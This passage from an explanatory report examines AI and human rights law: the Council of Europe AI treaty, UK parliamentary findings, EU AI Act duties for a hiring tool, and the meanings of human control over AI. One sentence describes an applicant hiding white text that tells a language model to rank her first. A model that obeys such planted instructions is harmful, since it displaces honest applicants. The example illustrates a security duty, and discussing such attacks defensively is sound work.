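The remaining provisions are often vague. Article 4 requires states to keep AI consistent with their existing human rights obligations but does not explain what those obligations mean for AI. An earlier feasibility study had identified this lack of detail as a gap for the treaty to fill, and Stoyanova concludes that the treaty did not fill it. She adds that the text refers in different places to "risks", "adverse impacts" and the "potential to interfere" with rights, without explaining how they differ.

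Stoyanova's overall verdict is milder than this list suggests. The AI Act sorts systems into risk levels, and a provider can sometimes avoid the strictest duties by showing that its system performs only a "narrow procedural task" or something similar. The Framework Convention has no such levels. She also expects its principles to help judges interpret older human rights law, and the Strasbourg court often consults other Council of Europe treaties. This could make a case like *K.U.* easier to win, because a government that had signed up to the principles would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the risks.

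### Is the treaty in force?

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not in force as of December 2026. It takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a member state and so does not count towards the three.

In late October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories to the treaty and one ratification, by the EU. Even if four more signatories had ratified immediately, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. None is an EU country, because the EU signed as a bloc.

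Some governments are nevertheless basing their plans on the treaty. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported that the Swiss government was relying on the treaty for its approach to AI and would take stock of where public authorities use the technology.

Until the treaty takes effect, governments have plenty of non-binding advice. In 2019 Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, published ten recommendations. She wanted public authorities to assess a system's effect on human rights before they bought or built it, and to turn down suppliers whose trade secrets hindered the assessment. A government that followed this advice would give developers a commercial reason to open their records. She also wrote that AI must always remain under human control, and that a person or an organisation must always be responsible for human rights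 violations.

The Council of Europe's April 2026 handbook covers what the European Convention and the European Social Charter already require of governments, whereas Mijatović told them what they should do. The Commissioner's list would be more useful to an official buying software. The handbook is more likely to help a lawyer, because a court can enforce the obligations it discusses, although the 2025 draft had no direct rulings on AI to draw on.

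### The gap at the design stage in the UK

The UK has human rights law but few AI-specific duties for developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) followed an inquiry of more than a year, in which members of both Houses of Parliament held ten evidence sessions and received over 70 written submissions.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British law mostly applies once somebody deploys a system, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. According to the committee, regulators cannot test systems before release or block a release that poses unacceptable risks. The government's AI Security Institute examines models, but only when developers agree.

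The committee also objected that large technology companies are too free to pass liability on to their customers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot a problem. A benefits office might have to answer for discrimination it could not have detected, because it never saw the data behind the scores. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

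The committee recommended an AI Bill with due diligence duties for everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI, graded by their role and the gravity of the risk. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance, and a single regulator could impose sanctions. This would write into law something like the voluntary steps in the UN principles. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee also wanted the bill to give full effect to the Framework Convention, and saw the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the due diligence duties.

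The committee links human rights to human control by recommending a ban on developing very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including AI able to "evade effective human control". Few official bodies have gone so far. The ban would be hard to apply because a regulator would have to predict what a system could do before it was finished.

UK regulators had focused more on funding. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that they called for more funding and closer cooperation at a hearing of the committee in February, and counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI. More funding would help, since regulators need staff to use their powers, but extra staff could not stop a harmful release if the law gave them no power to do so.

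A second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found similar gaps when it looked at safety and security. The problems listed in its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) included the lack of statutory access to models, pre-release safety evidence and the power to stop. The overlap strengthens the case that the UK has a gap, though neither committee can change the law. In July 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but by September 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

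### Can engineers work with human rights?

Supporters of a rights-based approach think it gives AI rules a firmer basis than company ethics. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and campaign groups, argued in its *GNI Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry* (2025) that international human rights law could help build public trust and protect freedoms. Judges have also spent decades applying these rights to particular facts, which is the more practical advantage.

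In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), for example, a private employer read an employee's messages, some of them to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for using a work account for personal messages. The Strasbourg court held that Romania had failed to protect his private life because its courts had not examined the monitoring properly. The Romanian courts should have asked whether he had notice of the monitoring, how far it went, what justified it, whether a less intrusive method would have been enough, what the consequences were for him and what safeguards he had.

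A developer of workplace monitoring software could address most of these questions in its design. The software could notify staff, collect message counts instead of contents by default, and restrict who sees the results. The employer decides why to monitor, but the software could at least require it to record a reason. The claim that rights give engineers nothing definite is therefore too strong.

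Equality is harder. Suppose the fraud tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and fraud is twice as common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People committing fraud | 100 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged by the tool | 60 | 30 |
| Honest people flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Share of fraud caught | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of honest people flagged | 6.7% | 3.2% |

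The tool catches the same share of fraud in both groups, and its flags are correct equally often. Yet an honest person in group A is about twice as likely to be investigated. Better programming cannot remove this conflict while the tool still makes mistakes. If *p* is the share of people committing fraud, *t* the share of fraud caught and *v* the share of flags that are correct, the share of honest people flagged equals *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*. When *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the share of honest people flagged must differ too.

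The right to non-discrimination does not specify which of these percentages an engineer should equalise. Under European discrimination law, a rule that puts one group at a disadvantage must have a legitimate aim and use appropriate and necessary means. Whether it does depends on facts that a developer may not have, such as how long an investigation lasts and whether payments continue in the meantime. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk partly by their risk to fundamental rights, and Stoyanova similarly argues that judging whether an interference with a right is proportionate is complex and depends on context.

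Technical standards can supply the missing numbers, and engineers are used to following them. But choosing between the percentages in the table is a political decision, because it means deciding who should bear the harm from the tool's mistakes. Stoyanova reports that critics of standard-setting object to leaving such decisions to private or unrepresentative bodies. She argues that the Framework Convention's reliability principle therefore requires more than standards, and that people must be able to challenge the presumption that compliant systems are lawful.

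Critics who call rights too indefinite are right that they don't set thresholds, but engineers often work from legal duties that are vague at the edges, such as the duty to make a product reasonably safe. They need someone with authority to settle the details and a record of the choices they made. A law could require the fraud tool's developer to document which error rates it compared, why it accepted the remaining difference and what it told the benefits office. A claimant's lawyer could then argue about that decision in court, which a general promise to respect human rights doesn't let her do.

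## What must developers do under the EU AI Act to protect fundamental rights?

The AI Act comes close to requiring such a record, at least from providers of high-risk systems. They must look for risks to fundamental rights, reduce them and document how they did it. Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

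Suppose a small firm builds and sells a tool that ranks job applicants. It works as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes. The software extracts qualifications and work history from each CV, converts them and the job description into lists of numbers, scores how well they match, and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

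### Banned features and the high-risk list

The firm must first check Article 5, which bans some uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Two others matter most for hiring. The firm may not sell a feature that reads applicants' emotions from their faces or voices in video interviews. Emotion recognition is illegal in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace. The firm also may not use photographs or other biometric data to infer an applicant's race, religion or sexual orientation. These bans protect privacy, dignity and equal treatment, and they have applied since February 2025.

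The ban on emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data. The Act's definition, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, is limited to such inferences, and the guidelines apply the same limit to the ban. The ban therefore does not cover a tool that guesses how keen an applicant is from the wording of her cover letter.

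Next, the firm has to work out whether its tool is high-risk. Annex III lists systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. The exception for narrow procedural tasks might cover software that copies dates and degrees from CVs into a spreadsheet. A ranking tool would not qualify, because the exception never covers systems that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to predict how well somebody will do a job.

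### Finding risks before release

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the tool is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the firm must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of what it learns after release. It must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control the ones it cannot remove, and give employers the information they need.

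Suppose the tool gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history. This would disadvantage many women who have taken time off to have children, threatening their right to equal treatment. The firm could make the tool ignore gaps. If recent experience matters for some jobs, the firm could restrict the feature to those jobs and warn employers about the effect. It should also expect some busy recruiters to automatically reject people with low scores, which is a foreseeable misuse.

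The firm must test the tool against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance, so it cannot choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. But the Act sets no numerical threshold for fairness. The firm picks its own, which need only be "appropriate" to the tool's purpose. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply in a trial, and the tool shortlists 80 men and 48 women. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, so the women's rate is 60% of the men's. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign of discrimination. If a firm under the Act set its threshold at 50%, a regulator could challenge it, but probably not until the tool was on sale.

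Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If an employer advertises a job only where young men will see it, Article 9 does not require the provider of its applicant-ranking system to fix that.

### Training data and bias

Many hiring tools learn from a company's past decisions, so they can easily reproduce discrimination. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool that had learned mostly from men's CVs. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

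The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists what a provider must do about this. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must examine them for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. This duty may be the most useful, because a record of past hires shows whom managers chose, not who would have done the job well. The article also highlights feedback loops. If the tool's shortlists determine who gets hired, and the provider later retrains the tool on those hires, an early bias can become stronger.

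Checking for bias brings the right to non-discrimination into conflict with the right to data protection. To find out whether the tool ranks ethnic minorities lower, the firm needs to know which applicants belong to them, but data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, health or religion. Under Article 4a, which the European Union added in the Omnibus, the firm may use such data where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must keep the data secure, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The Act already had a similar rule for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extended it to employers and other deployers, and to providers of systems that are not high-risk, but did not oblige them to look for bias.

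A firm that builds its tool on another company's language model may not know what went into that model. Punzi and colleagues, whose team included staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turned Articles 9 to 15 into a list of questions for developers of such tools. They found that missing information from the model's provider could prevent the firm from gathering the evidence it needs and the employer from supervising the tool properly. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on information and technical access. A small firm may have little power to negotiate the terms, although the model's provider has duties of its own.

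### Records, instructions and accuracy

Article 11 requires technical documentation before the tool goes on sale, with enough detail for an authority to check whether the tool complies. Under Article 12, the tool must record events automatically while it runs. These duties support the right to an effective remedy. If a rejected applicant sues, the documents may show how the tool weighed her experience, and the logs may show whether it was working normally on the day it assessed her. However, the Act gives authorities, but not applicants, access to the documentation, so an applicant would usually need a court or a regulator to obtain it.

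Article 13 requires the instructions for the employer to explain what the tool is for, how accurate it is, where it may fail and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. An employer who reads that the firm tested the tool only on applications for office jobs would know not to rely on it for hiring welders. Article 14 requires the tool to be designed so that people can oversee it.

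Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is hard to define in hiring because an employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done, whereas a medical test can be compared with a later diagnosis. The firm can measure whether its rankings agree with those of experienced recruiters, but this would count the recruiters' prejudices as correct answers.

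Security also matters for fairness. Article 15 requires measures against tampering with a model's training data and against inputs designed to make the model go wrong. For example, an applicant might hide white text on a white page that instructs the language model to rank her first. If the trick works, she takes an honest applicant's place on the shortlist.

### The company assesses itself

Before selling the tool, the firm must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets these requirements. Article 43 (reproduced in Springlex 2024) prescribes an internal procedure for the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring (point 4). The firm checks its own quality management system, documentation and development process, then signs a declaration and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside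 assessor, known as a notified body, and their providers can often avoid outside assessment by following official technical standards.

A provider that follows these harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026. The bodies published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

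The firm must also register the tool in an EU database under Article 49. Journalists, unions and applicants can look up the tool's purpose and instructions there, which gives them some chance of challenging it. But the database does not show which private employers use the tool, because only public authorities have to register as deployers.

### After the sale

Some problems appear only after the tool has been used on thousands of people, so Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs. Article 73 requires the firm to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them.

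The original Act, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces, defines a "serious incident" to include a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, even if nobody is injured. The Omnibus left this definition unchanged. Illegal discrimination in the tool's shortlists would therefore count. This is a real advance on ordinary product law, but the duty to report may produce few reports. Unlike a falling lift, discrimination usually shows up only when somebody compares results across many applicants, and the firm would then be reporting that its own product had helped an employer break the law.

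### What falls on the employer

The employer, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, monitor how it performs, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, which few rejected applicants would otherwise suspect.

Some deployers also have to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first using a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out what it must describe:

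- how, how long and how often the organisation will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

A public hospital hiring nurses with the ranking tool would have to do this, and so would a private company providing a public service. Banks and insurers must do it for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to, even if it rejects tens of thousands of applicants a year.

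The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such assessment. The European Parliament added one in 2023 and wanted it from nearly every deployer of a high-risk system. Parliament's version would also have required deployers to give up using a system if they could not find a way to mitigate its risks, but the final article does not. The hospital must send the assessment's results to the national authority, but it does not need approval and does not have to consult nurses first.

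Legal scholars have mostly tried to make the duty effective. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the assessment's origins and sets out the key elements for a model template. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, ask whether the assessment adequately safeguards human rights, particularly for people in more than one disadvantaged group. For example, a hiring tool can rank disabled women too low even if it treats women and disabled people, each taken as a group, fairly on average. An assessor who looks at one group at a time would miss this.

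The main effect on developers is indirect. The hospital has to base its assessment partly on the developer's instructions, and it may rely on an assessment the developer has already done. A developer that has done this work well should find it easier to sell to public bodies.

### Who is exempt

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A firm could therefore test a hiring tool on old CVs without the Act applying, but not on people currently applying for jobs.

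Releasing the software free under an open-source licence would not exempt the firm, because the open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems. Moving abroad would not exempt it either, because the Act applies to a provider outside the EU if it sells the tool in the EU or if somebody uses the tool's output there. Small companies have the same basic duties as large ones, but some of their paperwork is simpler.

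### Can a company judge risks to rights by itself?

The Act follows the EU's usual method for product safety. Lawmakers set general requirements, standards bodies fill in the details, and manufacturers check their own products in most cases. This method has worked reasonably well for toys and electrical goods. The central criticism of the Act is that it treats discrimination or a loss of privacy as a product hazard, like a sharp edge, that the manufacturer can measure and reduce to an acceptable level.

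Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider of a hiring tool makes that judgement. As with the fraud tool, whether the ranking tool discriminates illegally depends partly on facts its developer may not have, such as whether the job really requires recent experience. Testing the tool may therefore not settle the question, whereas an engineer can test how much weight a ladder will bear. The provider also profits from the sale, while the tool's mistakes harm applicants. And a right belongs to each person, so a woman whom the tool rejected because of her sex has a complaint even if the tool is fairer on average than the recruiters it replaced.

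Judges in human rights cases also weigh competing interests when they decide whether an interference is proportionate, so the contrast is easy to overstate. But unlike a court, the AI Act's internal procedure doesn't provide for a decision-maker who is independent of both sides or for hearing from the person affected.

Marion Ho-Dac, a law professor at Artois University in France, gives the Act more credit. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026), she argues that it combines product safety with the protection of rights, and that its new concept of a "risk to fundamental rights" may create a "human rights risk-based approach". She also proposes ways to put this approach into practice. Her argument is persuasive as an account of lawmakers' aims. Without the Act, few software firms would have to ask at the design stage whose rights their product might harm, although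 a firm can still answer that question in its own favour.

In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities recommended independent assessment for high-risk AI in general, as did the EESC, in an opinion by Catelijne Muller, and BEUC, the European consumers' organisation. Digital rights campaigners also objected to letting companies decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

EU lawmakers explain in the Act's preamble that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience with product safety and the risks here are of a different kind. The Commission can later require outside assessment for hiring and the other uses in Annex III without a new law. Defenders of self-assessment can also point out that authorities may demand documents and order a provider to withdraw a system.

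Outside assessment can also fail. The manufacturer chooses and pays the assessor, known as a notified body, so the assessor has a reason to be lenient. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which for years filled breast implants with industrial silicone. An assessor who knows about machinery might also know little about judging indirect discrimination.

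The lack of qualified assessors is a good reason to phase in outside checks, but not to let companies check themselves indefinitely. Hiring tools would be a sensible place to start, because there is a long record of discrimination cases to learn from and equality bodies in every member state already deal with them. These bodies could examine the tests and thresholds of the most widely used tools without certifying every product.

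The Omnibus changed how such bodies get information under Article 77 of the Act. They must now request a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act and must obtain the documents without undue delay. These bodies can still ask a company directly where other laws give them that power. A single point of contact is simpler for companies, but an equality body with few other powers now depends on how quickly that authority acts.

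### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records its vote for the agreed text on 16 June 2026. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The Commission had wanted their start to depend on when standards were ready, with the new dates as a final limit, but lawmakers made those dates fixed.

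| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test environments for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus postponed the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, including the impact assessment. In its preamble, the European Union blamed the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. The articles on registration and incident reports formally apply already, but in practice they won't cover hiring tools until December 2027, when the rules that classify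 those tools as high-risk begin to apply.

The delay could affect some products long after 2 December 2027. If the firm sells its first copy before that date, it can keep selling the tool afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but tools that private employers use have no such deadline. Most software changes often, so many tools will probably lose this exemption within a few years. Still, the rule gives firms a reason to release tools early and avoid significant design changes.

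Companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI; they need only take measures that support their learning. Medium-sized firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small business can now use a simplified form for technical documentation. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent safety rules by August 2028.

Rights groups opposed the plan from the start. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions signed an open letter against the Commission's wider digital package, which also included changes to data protection law. They saw it as a rollback of digital rights presented as simplification. One of the most contested AI proposals would have ended registration for systems with a use listed in Annex III that their providers consider not to be high-risk. The EU's data protection authorities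 also opposed this change in January 2026.

The critics partly succeeded. The final law keeps registration, and it allows the use of sensitive data for bias checks only where "strictly necessary", a stricter test than the Commission had proposed. But providers no longer have to publish a summary of why they consider a system not to be high-risk. Authorities can still request the full reasoning, while a union that suspects a vendor of abusing the exception can see only that the vendor has claimed it and on which ground.

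### Does the Act cost too much?

In its April 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost the organisation using the system €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

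These figures leave out the largest cost for some firms, which is a quality management system. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A medical device manufacturer probably has one already, but a start-up with ten employees and a hiring tool probably does not. The Omnibus lets most small and medium-sized companies meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, which only the very smallest could do before. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, it estimated that the measures for smaller companies would save at least €225 million a year. All these numbers are forecasts, and nobody can check them until the duties apply.

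Some critics think the Omnibus did not go far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has mainly given itself more time. She is largely right about the content of the rules for the ranking tool. In December 2027 the firm will face nearly the same requirements for risk management, data, records and accuracy that it would have faced in August 2026. But neither this similarity nor the delay shows whether those requirements are excessive.

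Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, deny that regulation and innovation are opposites. Two of the four authors work for companies in the Adevinta group, which runs online classified advertising sites, so support for the Act does not come only from campaigners. The paper cites aviation, where regulators kept tightening the rules as flying became safer. In 1959, a passenger in North America had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal accident per departure, and the chance has since fallen to about 1 in 29 million in the US and the EU. The example shows that a strictly regulated industry can thrive, but not how much of the improvement came from regulation rather than better engines and instruments, or whether the AI Act's particular duties are worth their cost.

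Their other argument, which applies more directly to the delay, draws on the Collingridge dilemma: nobody can foresee a technology's harms early on, and by the time the harms are obvious, the technology is difficult to change. By December 2027, many employers will have reorganised their recruitment around ranking tools. A firm can hardly show that its tool is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. The missing standards therefore explain why lawmakers postponed the technical requirements, but not why an employer needs another sixteen months before it has to tell applicants that software is helping to rank them.

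## What could "uninterrupted" human control mean?

No European law defines "uninterrupted" control, so people who demand control "at all times" could mean any of five things. The table lists them from strictest to loosest.

| Reading | Control lapses when | Closest European text |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every output | An output takes effect without approval | Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" |
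| A person watches continuously | Nobody is paying attention | Article 7(1) of the European Parliament's 2020 draft law, especially in Romanian |
| A person can step in or stop the system at any moment | Nobody can act in time | Parliament's May 2020 draft, on retrieving control "at any time" |
| People can withdraw any power they have given the system | They can no longer manage without it | Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, paragraph 9.3 |
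| People decide whether and how to use AI | AI comes into use, or stays in use, without anyone deciding that it should | EESC on "human in command" |

The benefits office's software makes 12,000 decisions a day, and 120 of them are wrong (both figures are invented).

### Approving every decision

To meet the strictest reading, a developer would build software that only proposes changes to payments. No change would take effect until a caseworker had confirmed it, so the software would need a queue, a screen showing the evidence for each proposal, and a record of who approved it. Proposals made outside working hours would stay in the queue until a caseworker returned. The software could not have a button that approves 200 files at once, or a timer that treats silence as consent.

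Reviewing 12,000 decisions at three minutes each takes 600 hours, or 75 people working eight-hour days without a break. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, would want more staff. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a workload limit for each shift and at least two independent reviewers for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. A second reviewer for every file would bring the total to 150 reviewers.

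The office could save most of this money by having the software flag the 2% of decisions with the lowest confidence scores and reviewing only those. Reviewing those 240 files takes 12 hours. But if the flags catch only half of the errors, 60 wrong decisions a day go through without anyone reading them.

Full approval takes 588 more hours a day and could catch 60 more errors, which is almost ten hours of work for each one. A city might well accept that to avoid wrongly cutting off somebody's income. However, the calculation assumes that reviewers notice every mistake. Only one in 100 of all decisions is wrong, compared with one in four of those flagged, so someone who reads only flagged files has more reason to stay alert. If reviewers catch half of the errors when they read every file and 90% when they read only flagged files, full approval lets 60 errors through and flagging lets 66 through.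 Full approval would then take fifty times as much work to prevent six more errors.

It might do better to choose files by what the claimant stands to lose. Suppose 600 of the daily decisions stop or reduce a payment, and these include 90 of the 120 errors. Reading all 600 takes 30 hours, which is a day's work for about four people. The other 30 errors are in decisions that grant or continue a payment, where a mistake is less likely to leave someone unable to pay rent.

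Adding reviewers does not fix a badly designed system, though. The EDPS considers that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design problem and should not be used until the developer has fixed it.

Approval of "every output" also depends on what counts as an output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless she objects, and brakes in an emergency before she could react. Requiring her approval for emergency braking would defeat its purpose.

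### Watching all the time

Uninterrupted control could also mean that a person watches the system while it acts by itself. The developer would build a live display with alerts and perhaps a check that the watcher is still paying attention. The benefits software makes a decision every 2.4 seconds over an eight-hour day, so the watcher could not read them all, but she could follow totals, such as the number of suspensions per hour. Having one person on watch day and night takes about five employees, far fewer than the 75 needed to approve every decision.

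Keeping those employees attentive is difficult. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). She was in the driver's seat the whole time, so formally the car's supervision never lapsed. US investigators found that Uber's system had not done enough to ensure that the driver was supervising the car.

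In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how a company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. She called this "an impossible task" and thought the operator could at best judge whether the computer's decisions looked acceptable overall.

The EDPS suggests moving staff between tasks and planting false anomalies for them to find. These measures may help, but employers need them because people cannot easily watch a reliable system for hours without losing concentration.

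### Being able to step in

Under the middle reading, people need the ability to intervene but do not have to be using it. A driver controls her brakes even when her foot is off the pedal. The developer would need to provide ways to override a single decision and to halt the whole system, both of which work even when the software is malfunctioning. The developer would also need to alert someone when there may be a reason to intervene.

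"At any moment" means little without a time limit. If *n* is the time it takes someone to notice a problem, *d* the time to decide what to do, *a* the time to act and *h* the time until the harm becomes irreversible, then she can prevent that harm only if

*n* + *d* + *a* < *h*.

Suppose the software wrongly suspends a claimant's payment overnight. The office notices after one day, decides within another day and restores the money two days later. If the claimant's rent is due in a week, four days is soon enough. But if a car is one second away from hitting a pedestrian, a driver who needs two seconds to react has no control over whether it does, even with her hands on the wheel.

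A developer can change either side of the inequality. Better alerts reduce *n*, and a 48-hour delay before suspensions take effect increases *h*. Baum and Laux would count a review during such a delay as live involvement, because the reviewer can act before the decision takes effect.

Control can lapse for organisational reasons too. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the classification, but the EDPS found that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Where managers banned overrides, advisers had no control over the classification.

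Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that control is a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and technology, and that an override gives little assurance if staff cannot use it in the time available. The EDPS wants operators to have "stop-the-line" authority, which would let them halt the entire system without risking punishment if they suspect a wider fault. A developer cannot give a customer's employees that right, but it can avoid undermining it, for example by not selling the customer a productivity report that counts overrides against staff.

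### Taking power back

The Assembly demands that people be able to withdraw a machine's authority. A system could meet this demand while running unwatched for months, as long as people could end the arrangement. The developer would keep permissions outside the software, so that the office using the system could remove its authority to suspend payments but still let it calculate them. The developer would also store the records in a form that caseworkers or a competing product could read.

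The office would also need enough staff to take over. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes per decision without the software, the office's 12,000 daily decisions would take 4,000 hours, or 500 full-time staff. An office that has kept only a handful of reviewers can switch the software off in seconds but cannot pay people the next morning. Control would have lapsed gradually as experienced caseworkers left, so nobody would notice a particular moment when it happened.

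The office could guard against this by processing one district's claims by hand for a week each year, or by keeping a simpler program in reserve. Both cost money. Paragraph 9.3 does not specify how quickly people must be able to take the power back.

### Deciding whether to use AI at all

Human command, as the EESC's Catelijne Muller described it, requires the least engineering. The developer would explain what the product does, leave optional AI features off by default, and avoid updates that add fraud scores to a program an office bought for storing files. If staff came to rely on those scores, the office would be using AI to judge claimants without having decided to.

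It is less clear who "people" are. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. The city council might be able to scrap the benefits software even though caseworkers cannot follow its individual decisions. The claimant might have no control at either level.

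Conversely, a developer that meets the strictest reading may still fail the looser ones. For example, caseworkers might approve every decision while the council is unable to leave a ten-year contract.

### Gates and switches

Being part of every decision is also different from being able to correct the system. Baum and Laux call a person's involvement *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and *corrective* if the process runs without her by default but she can prevent, change or override the result.

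A person's role in overseeing an AI system depends on what happens if she does nothing. If a suspension cannot take effect until she signs it, her approval is required, however routine signing has become. If it takes effect at midnight unless she objects, she has only a veto. A widely used scale of automation places these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, but Baum and Laux argue that the person has a different kind of role in each.

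In Baum and Laux's terminology, human oversight is a demanding form of corrective involvement. The overseer must be prepared for the job and able to monitor the system and intervene, so that its risks fall substantially. Each of the 75 reviewers in the benefits office handles 160 files a day. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on all of them without thinking takes part in every decision without overseeing the system. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared monitor of the kind the AI Act calls for may protect people better than a person in the decision chain, which the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require.

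Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people assigned to review an automated system's output may have little control over it. From 2016 to 2019, the system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

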